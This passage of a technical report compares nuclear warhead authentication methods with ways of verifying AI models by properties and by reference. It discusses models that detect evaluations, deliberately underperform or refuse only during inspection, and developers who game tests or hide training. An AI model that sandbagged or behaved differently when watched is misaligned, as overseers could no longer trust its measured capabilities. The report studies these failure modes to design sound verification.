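If both spectra contained 262,144 counts, the number in the Princeton template, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 0.45 percentage points only once in 100 comparisons. The calculation uses the whole spectrum rather than the peaks of particular isotopes. The designers chose this so that everyone could discuss the method without touching on classified information.

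The second check compares the total count rate, which indicates how much surface the item presents to the detector. It is meant to catch hoaxes with the wrong size or shape.

The third check tests whether someone has removed material from the interior. The parties place a sheet of polyethylene in front of the gamma-ray detector. Neutrons from fissions throughout the item enter the plastic, where hydrogen nuclei capture some of them and emit 2.223 MeV gamma rays. The height of the resulting peak in the spectrum rises with the item's fissile mass, so the same detector can now respond to material deep inside the metal. Plutonium-240 produces most of the spontaneous fissions, so the peak is a good guide to mass only if the isotopic mix is correct, which the first check must establish.

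The team tested the concept on simulated plutonium items in various configurations. The results suggest that the three checks can distinguish a valid item from a variety of invalid ones, including the one that a surface measurement misses. This supports the physics of the method, but a simulation leaves out unsteady detectors, imperfect positioning and differences between genuine warheads. Uranium emits very few neutrons, so *Low-resolution Gamma-ray Spectrometry for an Information Barrier Based on the Template-Matching Approach* (Glaser and Göttsche, 2016) proposes adding a californium-252 source to cause fissions in the item.

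### Copying a signature

A more ambitious host might try to reproduce the signature with other radioactive materials. Fichtlscherer and Göttsche (2021), in *Can We Fake Gamma Emissions Of Nuclear Warheads?*, simulated the gamma rays from a published notional weapon design and searched for combinations of isotopes with a similar spectrum. They found that a sharper detector makes such hoaxes harder to design. But a blurred spectrum protects the host's secrets better, so the parties cannot maximize both secrecy and resistance to hoaxes.

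*Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (Fichtlscherer and Kütt, 2024) simulates hoaxes that a cheating host might use against three template systems: TRIS and two Princeton instruments, the Information Barrier eXperimental (IBX) and its successor, IBX II. The hoaxes were warheads with reactor-grade plutonium, mixtures of gamma-emitting isotopes, and mixtures that also included a neutron source. The paper concludes that numerous signatures are not unique and may be open to imitation. This is the most direct evidence against the belief that templates resist deception, but it comes from modeled warheads and covers only passive gamma rays, not templates made from neutron images or resonances.

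The same study found that systems with few energy bins have limited ability to handle warheads of varying ages. Tolerances wide enough to accept older warheads also make it easier for hoaxes to pass. An attribute test has less of this problem because the isotopic ratio of plutonium changes very little over decades and the limit allows a wide margin.

Kane and colleagues propose measuring the energies of the neutrons as well. A gamma ray from a fission starts a clock, and a neutron reaching a second detector about a metre away stops it. The flight time gives the neutron's energy. Brookhaven built such a system and tested it with a californium source and substitutes for high explosive. The team reports that the data clearly distinguish plutonium oxide from metal. It also expects the high-energy part of the spectrum to show whether the neutrons come from plutonium, which would make it harder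 to pass off another neutron source as plutonium.

### Are templates really harder to cheat?

Yan and Glaser describe a "broad consensus" that templates suit a treaty covering many items of the same type, while attributes suit items of different types with similar features. They add that specialists generally consider templates "more robust against cheating" and attributes a useful complement. They also cite two practical advantages of the attribute approach, which can use unclassified test standards and requires no stored secrets.

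Much of this judgement rests on argument rather than experiment. Yan and Glaser take their comparison table from a 2003 book edited by Nicholas Zarimpas for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The table's wording is close to that of the paper Kane and colleagues wrote three years earlier, which contrasts evaluating a single item with comparing it to a reference item. Kane and colleagues argued that templates allow tighter tolerances, but they had no hoax experiments to support this, and their laboratory had developed CIVET, a template instrument. Their reasoning is still sound for dimensions and other properties that the parties cannot discuss openly.

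AWE's study concluded that radiation measurements can provide quantitative information on single-stage plutonium warheads, but that accuracy falls as the design becomes more complex. This limits attribute tests more than template comparisons, which can work without those quantities.

The National Research Council considers both approaches relatively complicated and better suited to authenticating weapons before dismantlement than to routine checks of declared stocks. It argues that a host usually has little reason to claim that an object in a storage bunker is a weapon when it is not. It says the recurring challenge with templates is knowing whether the items presented for templating are authentic.

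A simple calculation shows how much a doubtful reference item matters. Let r be the probability that it is genuine. Suppose a hoax passes the attribute test with probability a, passes against a genuine reference item with probability b, and always passes against a false one. Its chance of passing the template test is:

(1 − r) + r b

This is lower than a when:

r > (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If b is 1 per cent, the result depends mainly on how well the hoax does in the attribute test:

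| Chance that the hoax passes the attribute test | Confidence in the reference item needed for the template to be safer |
|---|---|
| 5% | Over 96% |
| 50% | Over 51% |
| 95% | Over 5% |

The first row describes a crude hoax, such as a container with no plutonium. The attribute test is the better choice against it unless the inspector is almost certain that the reference item is genuine. The last row describes a hoax made to satisfy the published limits. The attribute test offers almost no protection against this hoax, so a template is safer even if the reference item is probably false. A determined host would build the second kind, so the argument for templates holds even when the inspector has considerable doubt about the reference item, unless b is large. The 2024 simulations suggest that b may be large for instruments that use only a few bins of gamma-ray data.

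### Why American work moved to attributes

Yan and Glaser give two reasons why most research moved from templates to attributes. Nobody had resolved the concerns about the sensitivity of templates, and in the 1990s the United States and Russia needed to agree on how to confirm that plutonium destined for the Mayak store came from weapons.

Because the store would accept components from many types of weapon, template matching would have required a template for each, and Russia would have had to let a classified record of every type exist between inspections. With attributes, negotiators could agree on a few public limits for the whole store, and engineers from both sides could test the instruments together on unclassified plutonium. The parties also wanted to know only that the plutonium had come from weapons, and did not need to identify the weapon.

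Template work continued on a smaller scale, and Sandia developed TRIS between 1999 and 2001. Interest in templates revived with the Princeton and MIT methods, which compare two items without producing the secret values. An attribute instrument has to produce them, because it calculates a mass before comparing it with a limit. It therefore depends on an information barrier, and Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet successfully authenticated one. In the Los Alamos demonstration, the American side had certified the barrier for use on a classified object, but the Russian visitors could not check it.

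What a treaty is likely to cover has changed too. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) describes inspections of hundreds or thousands of warheads and components in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Many of these items would be of the same type, which favours templates.

Yan and Glaser expected the first jointly developed systems to use attributes, because several nuclear-armed states had already built such a system. They proposed that an international network of laboratories agree on a minimum set of attributes. The states broadly accepted the presence of plutonium or highly enriched uranium as an attribute, but had not agreed on exact limits or on attributes of shape. Yan and Glaser also wanted a "universal test object", a common item on which laboratories could compare attribute and template systems. Without one, most claims about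 which approach is more robust rest on comparisons of different instruments tested on different objects.

### Attributes for every item, templates for a few

In the simplest combination, which Tewell suggested, the parties test the proposed reference item for attributes before they make a template from it. Kane and colleagues propose using both methods during inspections as well. They borrow the idea from the IAEA, whose inspectors check many items of nuclear material quickly for gross errors and measure some more precisely. In a warhead inspection, every item would have to pass a quick attribute test, and inspectors would then compare some items, and any whose results looked anomalous, with a template. Glaser and colleagues similarly see a gamma-ray template as a first layer, followed by more demanding measurements of randomly selected items.

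Suppose a host presents 300 items, of which 10 per cent are hoaxes built to pass the attribute test. The inspector picks 22 at random for the template comparison. If the comparison detects a hoax with probability d, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.1 d)²²

The inspector's chance of catching at least one hoax is 90 per cent if the comparison never misses one, 87 per cent if it detects nine in ten, and 68 per cent if it detects half. Random sampling makes up for much of the instrument's weakness, provided that the host cannot predict which items she will choose and no item is dismantled before she chooses.

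Sampling also reduces false alarms. At the Princeton limit, 0.16 per cent of genuine items fail by chance. If all 300 items were genuine, comparing every one with the template would carry a 38 per cent chance of at least one false rejection, while comparing 22 would carry a 3.5 per cent chance.

The National Research Council gives a formula for how far a clean result should change the inspector's mind:

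C′ = C / [1 − P (1 − C)]

C is her earlier estimate of the probability that the host is complying, P is the probability that the inspection would have exposed cheating, and C′ is her new estimate. If she began 90 per cent confident and the inspection had a 90 per cent chance of exposing the hoaxes, 22 matches would raise her confidence to about 99 per cent. If she were more suspicious and began at 50 per cent, the same result would raise it only to 91 per cent.

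Attribute measurements can also link a weapon to its parts. The National Research Council suggests checking whether the mass and age of the plutonium in a pit match those measured in the weapon before dismantlement. Because this check compares two measurements of the same item, it needs neither a public limit nor a reference item from another warhead. It would detect the substitution of a stored pit of a different age, but not one of similar mass and age. The plutonium's mass and age are also harder to measure in the assembled weapon.

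A physical mark would be more specific. One proposal, called pit stuffing, is to insert a wire into a hollow pit through the narrow tube that normally admits gas. The wire would disable the weapon immediately, and nobody could remove it without taking the pit apart. The inspector would check for the wire before and after dismantlement. This would connect the pit to the weapon, but the inspector would still have to establish that the weapon was real when the host inserted the wire.

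### Masks over a punched card

The Princeton punched card allows another combination, in which a host discloses one feature of a secret template as an attribute and keeps the rest hidden. TRIS cannot do this because it signs the template data as a single block.

Each of the 12 counts on the card is a 24-digit binary number. After the instrument has displayed the card's hash, the parties lay an opaque mask over the card, with openings above agreed positions. To show that a count is below 8,192, for example, the mask exposes the first 11 digits. If all 11 are zero, the count is at most 8,191, the largest number the remaining 13 digits can represent. Every later item has to match the same card, so a limit the inspector has seen once applies to the whole type, within the test's tolerance.

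Glaser and colleagues give four examples:

- The first mask covers everything.
- The second shows that every count is below 262,144 and whether it is odd or even. The limit discloses nothing, since all 12 counts together add up to 262,144. The last digits provide a small check on the card, because an even total requires an even number of odd counts.
- The third confirms the upper limits on bins 5 to 12 mentioned earlier.
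- The fourth discloses bin 11, which the calibration thorium dominates, so the inspector can check that the calibration is plausible and that no hidden source has disturbed it.

If the host later agrees to disclose more, the parties need only a new mask, and the card and its hash stay the same. But the host cannot withdraw what it has already shown, and some disclosures reveal more than they appear to. For example, if the thorium adds 10 counts per second to bin 11 and the mask reveals 1,310 counts there, the measurement must have taken about 131 seconds, with the detector registering about 2,000 counts per second in all. Glaser and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that the instrument could hide the measuring time by waiting before it shows a result, but fully disclosing bin 11 would largely defeat that precaution.

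They also suggest that masks could help confirm limits on the mass of plutonium. The inspector would need the count rate as well as the bins, because the bins mainly describe the shape of the spectrum, and even then she could infer only a minimum mass. Masks are better suited to excluding implausible templates, such as one with a large signal at energies where a warhead should have little.

### After a failed test

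A failure could mean that the item is a hoax, that chance produced an unusual measurement, or that a genuine item differs from what the parties expected. How suspicious the inspector should be depends on how common hoaxes are. If one item in 1,000 is a hoax, every hoax fails and 0.16 per cent of genuine items also fail, the probability that a failed item is a hoax is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0016 × 0.999) = 38%

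Most single failures would therefore be false alarms. If the same item fails an independent second measurement, the probability rises to 99.7 per cent.

That second figure assumes that chance causes all false rejections. A warhead that fails because of its age or container will fail again however often the parties measure it, so a third and fourth measurement add little. The parties can instead check the instrument with a known source, measure the reference item again, move the warhead to a standard container, or run an attribute test. An item that fails the template comparison but clearly passes the attribute test contains weapon-grade plutonium. It might be older than the others, or it might be a geometric hoax. The parties could then place the item under seal and compare its pit with a separate template once the host has dismantled it.

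The treaty has to say who must resolve the doubt. For vehicles and objects leaving a monitored site, the National Research Council would require the host to prove that they contain no undeclared weapon. START I used a similar rule and allowed radiation measurements to show that an object was not a weapon. A host can usually meet this burden, because an ordinary object has no secrets, so the inspector can look at it. The same rule would be much harsher on the host if a warhead were rejected, because the host cannot open it for inspection. Kane and colleagues expect the parties either to negotiate the follow-up procedures or to develop them from experience. Agreeing on them in advance is safer, because once an item has failed, each side will know which rule favours it.

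Tewell raises the related question of whether the host needs to demonstrate a "true negative", a correct rejection of an item that should fail. The argument for requiring one is strong, because a single correct rejection rules out an instrument that always shows a pass.

The parties can show that an attribute instrument rejects items that should fail by testing it with unclassified plutonium on the wrong side of each limit, as the Russian institute did for the AVNG. Template instruments are harder to test. An empty container would be safe to use, but would show only that the instrument can reject an empty container. Plutonium objects of known mass would test the instrument more rigorously, but comparing them with a warhead's template could disclose what the warhead contains. In the Princeton neutron method, a rejection would also expose part of the secret preload.

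A warhead of another declared type is a reasonable compromise for demonstrating a rejection on instruments that show only pass or fail. The host has already disclosed that the two types differ, and the Pantex demonstration showed that their signatures are easy to tell apart. The inspector should choose when to present it, so that nobody can rig the display for that measurement. For methods that reveal a secret pattern after a failure, the host could demonstrate a rejection on two unclassified objects, with a preload made only for them. Neither demonstration shows that the instrument would reject a carefully built hoax. Testing that requires people who are free to design hoaxes and try them on the equipment, and most such tests so far have been simulated.

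## Verifying an AI model by its properties

The developer of an advanced AI model may have to show a regulator or a rival state that the model complies with a rule, such as a limit on how well it can carry out cyberattacks. The simplest proof would be to hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its responses, but anyone with a copy could then run the model. The developer therefore has as much reason to withhold the weights as a host has to keep a warhead's container closed. A property check instead compares a measured characteristic of the model with an agreed limit, as an attribute test does with plutonium mass.

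Several researchers have looked to nuclear arms control for help with this problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states verified nonproliferation treaties, US-Russian arms limits and test bans. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be ones states had managed before. But he found "no obvious analogues" in nuclear verification for inspecting software or computer hardware. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools the IAEA uses to monitor nuclear programmes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check nuclear measurements against objective physical standards, but AI has no equivalent.

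The lessons in these works come mainly from inspections, accounting and treaty politics. The comparison with warhead attributes below is this report's own.

The closest link is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers rules that the parties can express as "measurable properties" of models, data and code. It splits verification into four tasks for the inspector: confirming that the developer produced its models and outputs as declared, confirming that these have the required properties, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A property check covers only the second task, and a cheating developer will exploit whichever task the inspector does worst. Warhead authentication likewise cannot find undeclared warheads.

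### Training compute as a threshold

The best-known numerical limit for AI models applies to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. A model above the limit is still legal, but its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The developer may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

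A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are, in effect, the weights, and the tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

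6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 10 per cent below the EU limit. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the limit.

The parties would have to agree on which weights and which computation to count. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who put all the weights into the formula would get 9 × 10²⁵, which would place the model above the limit instead of below it. The formula also leaves out any computation the developer spends on generating text for the model to learn from.

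### Checking the figure

The developer supplies both numbers in the formula, so the inspector needs an independent estimate. One comes from the chips:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 26 days. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which agrees with the declaration. At 50 per cent they perform 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the model is over the limit. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates can't tell which utilisation the chips achieved.

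Counting the chips is the easier part. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and check them for tampering, under an arrangement like the START treaty's. Krawec proposes a hardware inventory modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international authority can demand such a list.

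Baker and colleagues describe a method for finding out what the chips did that combines two checks. The inspector repeats parts of the declared work on a computer cluster that both sides have secured and compares the results. She also uses power meters and other sensors to estimate the data centre's total work, then checks that the declared jobs add up to that amount. Baker and colleagues still list predicting a job's utilisation and power draw as an unsolved problem.

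The limit's usefulness depends on the size of the error in the inspector's estimate. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the true value, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations will appear to be under the limit about a third of the time. A run has to reach about 1.5 × 10²⁵ before she catches it 95 per cent of the time. A developer could also split the training between a declared data centre and a hidden one, keeping each part small enough to miss. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at, for example, half the overall limit.

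Closer monitoring reduces these errors but reveals more. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold. A monitor trying to establish the size of a run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of bare compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley wants a monitoring system to separate the compliance result from everything else and let the inspected party confirm what information left the building, but considers it conjecture that this can work against a hostile state. Warhead inspectors have the same problem with information barriers.

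### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

Even a perfect count of training operations would be a poor measure of what a model can do. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens also takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but that model would not have the same abilities as the one in the earlier example. A model's abilities also depend on the content of its training text, which the count does not measure. Plutonium mass has a similar weakness, since it does not depend on the plutonium's shape.

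The link between plutonium and danger is more stable than the link between training compute and capability, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. Daley warns that more efficient training may let a developer stay below the compute threshold and still produce the capability the threshold was meant to catch. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, an eighth of the limit. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which does not add to its training compute.

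Daley still defends compute as a near-term measure, because a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it leaves evidence before the model is complete. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold a fixed limit indefinitely, and see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences. A compute threshold is therefore better for deciding which models to examine closely than for certifying that a model is harmless.

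### Proving a test score

That closer examination would usually include testing what the model can do. One of the example rules in Baker's 2023 study would stop a model's training once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a specified level on an objective benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

The inspector could test the public version of the model, but a developer may keep its most capable model for internal use. If the developer runs the test and reports the score, it could invent the score or test a different model. The inspector needs evidence that one fixed set of weights produced the score. The developer can commit to the weights in advance by publishing their hash, the kind of short code that protects the Princeton template card.

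South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, produce the evidence with mathematics. They use a form of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Software converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations. From these it creates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for the inspector.
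2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and records its answers.
3. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that weights with the published hash produce that answer from that question.
4. The inspector checks the proofs and works out the score, without seeing the weights.

If the individual answers are sensitive, the developer can add another proof that discloses only the final score. A user who later doubts that a particular answer came from the tested model can challenge the developer to prove it. The method still reveals the general type of model.

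The difficulty is the cost of step 3. South and colleagues measured it for several small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

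The language model took longest because it performs the most operations per output, even though it has fewer parameters than the image generator. Each token it generates also requires a separate proof. A test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take about 32 days on one machine. A model with 100 billion parameters would be 400,000 times larger than this one.

Specialised methods are much faster. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a system that could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 questions would take about ten days. This is practical for an occasional treaty inspection, but the most advanced models are larger, and tests of their dangerous abilities can involve long sequences of actions.

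### Testing inside sealed hardware

A faster method replaces the mathematical proof with a trusted chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. When the environment starts, the hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded. The developer and the auditor check that record, then send in the encrypted weights and test. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

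Their prototype ran Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud. They rounded each weight to 4 bits to fit the model into the available memory. The sealed version produced 1.84 tokens per second, while an ordinary graphics chip running the model at 16 bits produced 202. The sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the ordinary chip's $0.12. A test that generates a million tokens would take over six days and cost $58 on the sealed version.

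Most of the overhead comes from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in sealing to cut it to as little as fivefold, but at the time that sealing did not extend across the several chips a larger model needs.

A sealed environment does the same job as an information barrier. A single pass or fail discloses one bit, whereas 100 billion weights stored at 16 bits each contain 1.6 trillion bits. The inspector could still learn more by repeating the test with different limits, as she could with plutonium mass, so the parties would have to restrict repeated tests here too.

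The test may need as much protection as the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons: a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a developer who has seen the questions can train the model to pass them without meeting the purpose of the rule. Training on the questions resembles building a hoax to satisfy published attribute limits, but the parties to a warhead inspection can publish those limits and still hope that the physics makes them hard to imitate.

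Both parties also have to trust the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that their method depends on the chip's vendor, in this case Amazon. The parties could run the test on hardware from several vendors and choose which result to believe, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the weights. The UK AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have already tried this kind of confidential testing. Harack considers the technology good enough for commercial models, but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

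For state secrets, he points to a design in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The developer's computers would generate codes that make any later change to the data detectable without revealing the data. A neutral data centre under joint supervision would later check the data against the codes and run the tests. This is close to joint custody of a warhead template. Nobody has yet shown that the design can withstand a state's intelligence services.

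### When the same weights earn different scores

A valid proof can still mislead, because a model's score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks, controls what the model can remember and may give it tools. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with a basic harness and 95 per cent with one that manages its working memory better. If a rule capped the score at 80 per cent, the model would comply only when tested with the basic harness.

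A zero-knowledge proof or a sealed environment could correctly certify either number, so the rule has to specify the harness as well as the test. Even then, a user who improves the harness can get better performance from the model than the inspector measured.

The *Attestable Audits* experiment produced such a difference. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.1 scored 51.4 per cent in the sealed environment and 58.9 per cent on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the rounded weights and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. Under a cap of 55 per cent, the model would have failed on the graphics chip but passed in the sealed environment that makes the test trustworthy.

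Chance adds to the uncertainty. With 500 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A model whose true score is 57 per cent would score below a 55 per cent cap about 18 per cent of the time. Using 2,000 questions would reduce this to between 3 and 4 per cent, but would not correct for a weak harness.

Plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest operator might spot an inspector's questions from their wording or from the internet address they come from. A sealed environment hides the address, but the model still receives the wording. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts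 of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. A model that detects a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, but it could.

The inspector could make the test harder to recognize by drawing questions from the model's actual use, or by examining a random sample of past conversations inside the sealed environment. Either method would require access to users' data and would reveal little about a dangerous ability that no user had yet asked the model to show.

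### The reversed incentive

A host that earns credit for dismantled warheads may present a lesser item as a warhead, but a developer under a cap gains by making a powerful model look weaker. The developer could omit part of a training run from its declaration, test the model with a poor harness or train it to fail certain questions. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform as one way an audit can fail the public.

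Reversing the threshold from a minimum to a maximum changes which measurement errors are dangerous. TRADS measured 290 g for a plutonium ball that held 2,230 g. This error would reject an honest host's item under a rule requiring at least 500 g, but under a rule allowing at most 500 g, it would pass an item with more than four times the permitted amount.

Like that reading, a test score is only a lower limit on how well the model can do under the test conditions. It is good evidence that a model reaches some standard, but weak evidence that the model stays below one.

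Developers make claims of the first kind. South and colleagues were concerned with customers, who may pay for a capable model and receive a cheaper one. A proven score helps there because the seller, like a host presenting a fake warhead, is tempted to overstate what it has. A rule that a model must refuse at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests also sets a minimum, but a model that recognises the test could refuse during the inspection and comply with such requests afterwards.

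To check a cap, the inspector has to try to raise the score herself. She could use the best harness she can build, give the model more computing time, or train it further on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. This requires much deeper access than asking a fixed list of questions. Baker and colleagues think people or AI agents might be able to do this open-ended testing inside a sealed environment, but warn that human testers make it harder to protect the developer's secrets.

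Training compute can help expose a model that underperforms on purpose. If a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train but scores no better than models that took a tenth as much, the inspector has a reason to investigate. The mismatch would not prove cheating, because the developer may have trained the model badly. But to avoid suspicion, a dishonest developer would have to hide the training run as well as the model's ability.

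## Verifying an AI model against a reference

A test score applies only to the model tested. A developer could submit a well-behaved model for evaluation but offer customers a different one, and a company that runs another developer's model could cut costs by secretly switching to a smaller version. A reference check looks for such swaps by testing whether the model in use matches a designated one, such as the model a regulator evaluated. As with a warhead template, the parties do not have to set a limit for each property.

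Inspectors of AI models can also demand an exact match, because two copies of a model's weights can be identical down to the last bit, unlike two measurements of a warhead.

### Matching the weights exactly

When evaluators finish testing a model, they can record the hash of its weights. An inspector later uses a trusted computer to hash the weights on the developer's servers and compares the two codes. As with the Princeton template card, she sees only the code and not the secret data.

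Changing one bit of the input to a good hash function changes about half the bits of the output. If a single bit differs between two copies of a model with 100 billion weights, their hashes look as unrelated as those of models from two different companies, so the inspector can tell that something changed but not whether it matters.

Harmless conversions therefore fail the hash check too. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster and needs less memory. The common 16-bit format bf16, for instance, can represent numbers between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of about 0.0039, so a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.7305. The conversion changes most weights slightly, and although the model may behave almost exactly as before, its hash will no longer match the reference, just as if the developer had substituted another model. The parties can avoid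 this false rejection by recording a hash for each approved version or by agreeing on a conversion procedure that the inspector can repeat.

A verifier first has to decide what counts as the same model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines a model's identity by its family and number of parameters, and treats versions with different numerical precision as variants of the same model. That definition may suit a customer who wants the product she paid for. A safety rule needs a narrower one, because a developer could retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without changing its family or size.

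A matching hash also does not show that the hashed weights produce the answers users receive. The developer could keep the approved file on a disk and run something else. Hardware attestation, which the sealed capability tests also relied on, can rule this out. The sealed environment's hardware signs the hash of the weights it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed statement includes a random number from the inspector, so the developer cannot replay an old statement. If the environment also signs each answer, a user can link that answer to the approved weights.

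Both sides again have to trust the manufacturer, and attestation covers only the machines that provide it. A developer could send the inspector's questions to an attested server and everyone else's to an ordinary one, unless the rule requires a signature on every answer.

### Comparing answers

An outsider who can only send prompts to a service has to judge it by its answers. Language models normally choose each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same model gives varying answers to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers statistically:

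1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue.
2. She collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference model and as many from the service, using the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, she measures their similarity as the share of positions where they have the same token or character.
4. She calculates the distance between the two collections.
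5. She compares sets of reference answers with one another to find how large a distance chance alone produces, and rejects the service if its distance is larger than nearly all of these.

The distance is:

similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

If the averages are 20, 22 and 19 per cent, the distance is 0.20 + 0.22 − 0.38 = 0.04. For identical models, the three averages differ only by chance, so the distance is close to zero.

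In simulations with a 5 per cent false-rejection rate, the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but that difference would matter to few inspectors. It detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but caught some swaps within the Llama family, such as Llama-3.1 8B for Llama-3.1 70B, only about three-quarters of the time.

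Gao and her colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven services failed, and Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The test cannot identify the cause, which might be quantization or a software fault. A pass is also weak evidence. Together.ai disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its services passed, so either the tested ones ran at normal precision or the test missed the change. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai.

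### How many answers are enough?

A simpler test shows how the required number of answers depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the reference model answers 60 per cent of a set of sensitive questions and refuses the rest, while a modified version answers 55 per cent. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of rejecting an honest provider and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the modified model. The number of answers she needs from each model is:

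n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two answer rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. The calculation gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| Reference rate | Rate of the other model | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
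| 60% | 40% | 94 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% | 59% | 37,800 |

If the auditor already knows the reference's rate almost exactly from heavy sampling, about 760 answers from the service are enough to detect the five-point difference. Gao and colleagues' test can work with 250 answers each from the service and the reference because it uses the whole text of each answer.

The more often an honest provider is audited, the more likely it is to fail at least once by chance. With independent monthly tests and a 5 per cent false-rejection rate, that chance is 46 per cent over a year. At 1 per cent, the rate Gao and colleagues chose for their commercial audit, it is 11 per cent.

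A provider can also mix the models. If it sends only one request in ten to the model with the 55 per cent rate, the overall rate falls to 59.5 per cent, and the auditor needs about 151,000 answers from each side. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore looks for individual answers that are improbable under the claimed model. Diverted requests leave a few anomalous answers, whereas an honest provider's choice of settings shifts the whole batch. Honest providers do not all run a model the same way, so the method also compares the service with a range of legitimate settings.

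*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries needed to catch such mixing as:

queries = ln(1/δ) / (ε q)

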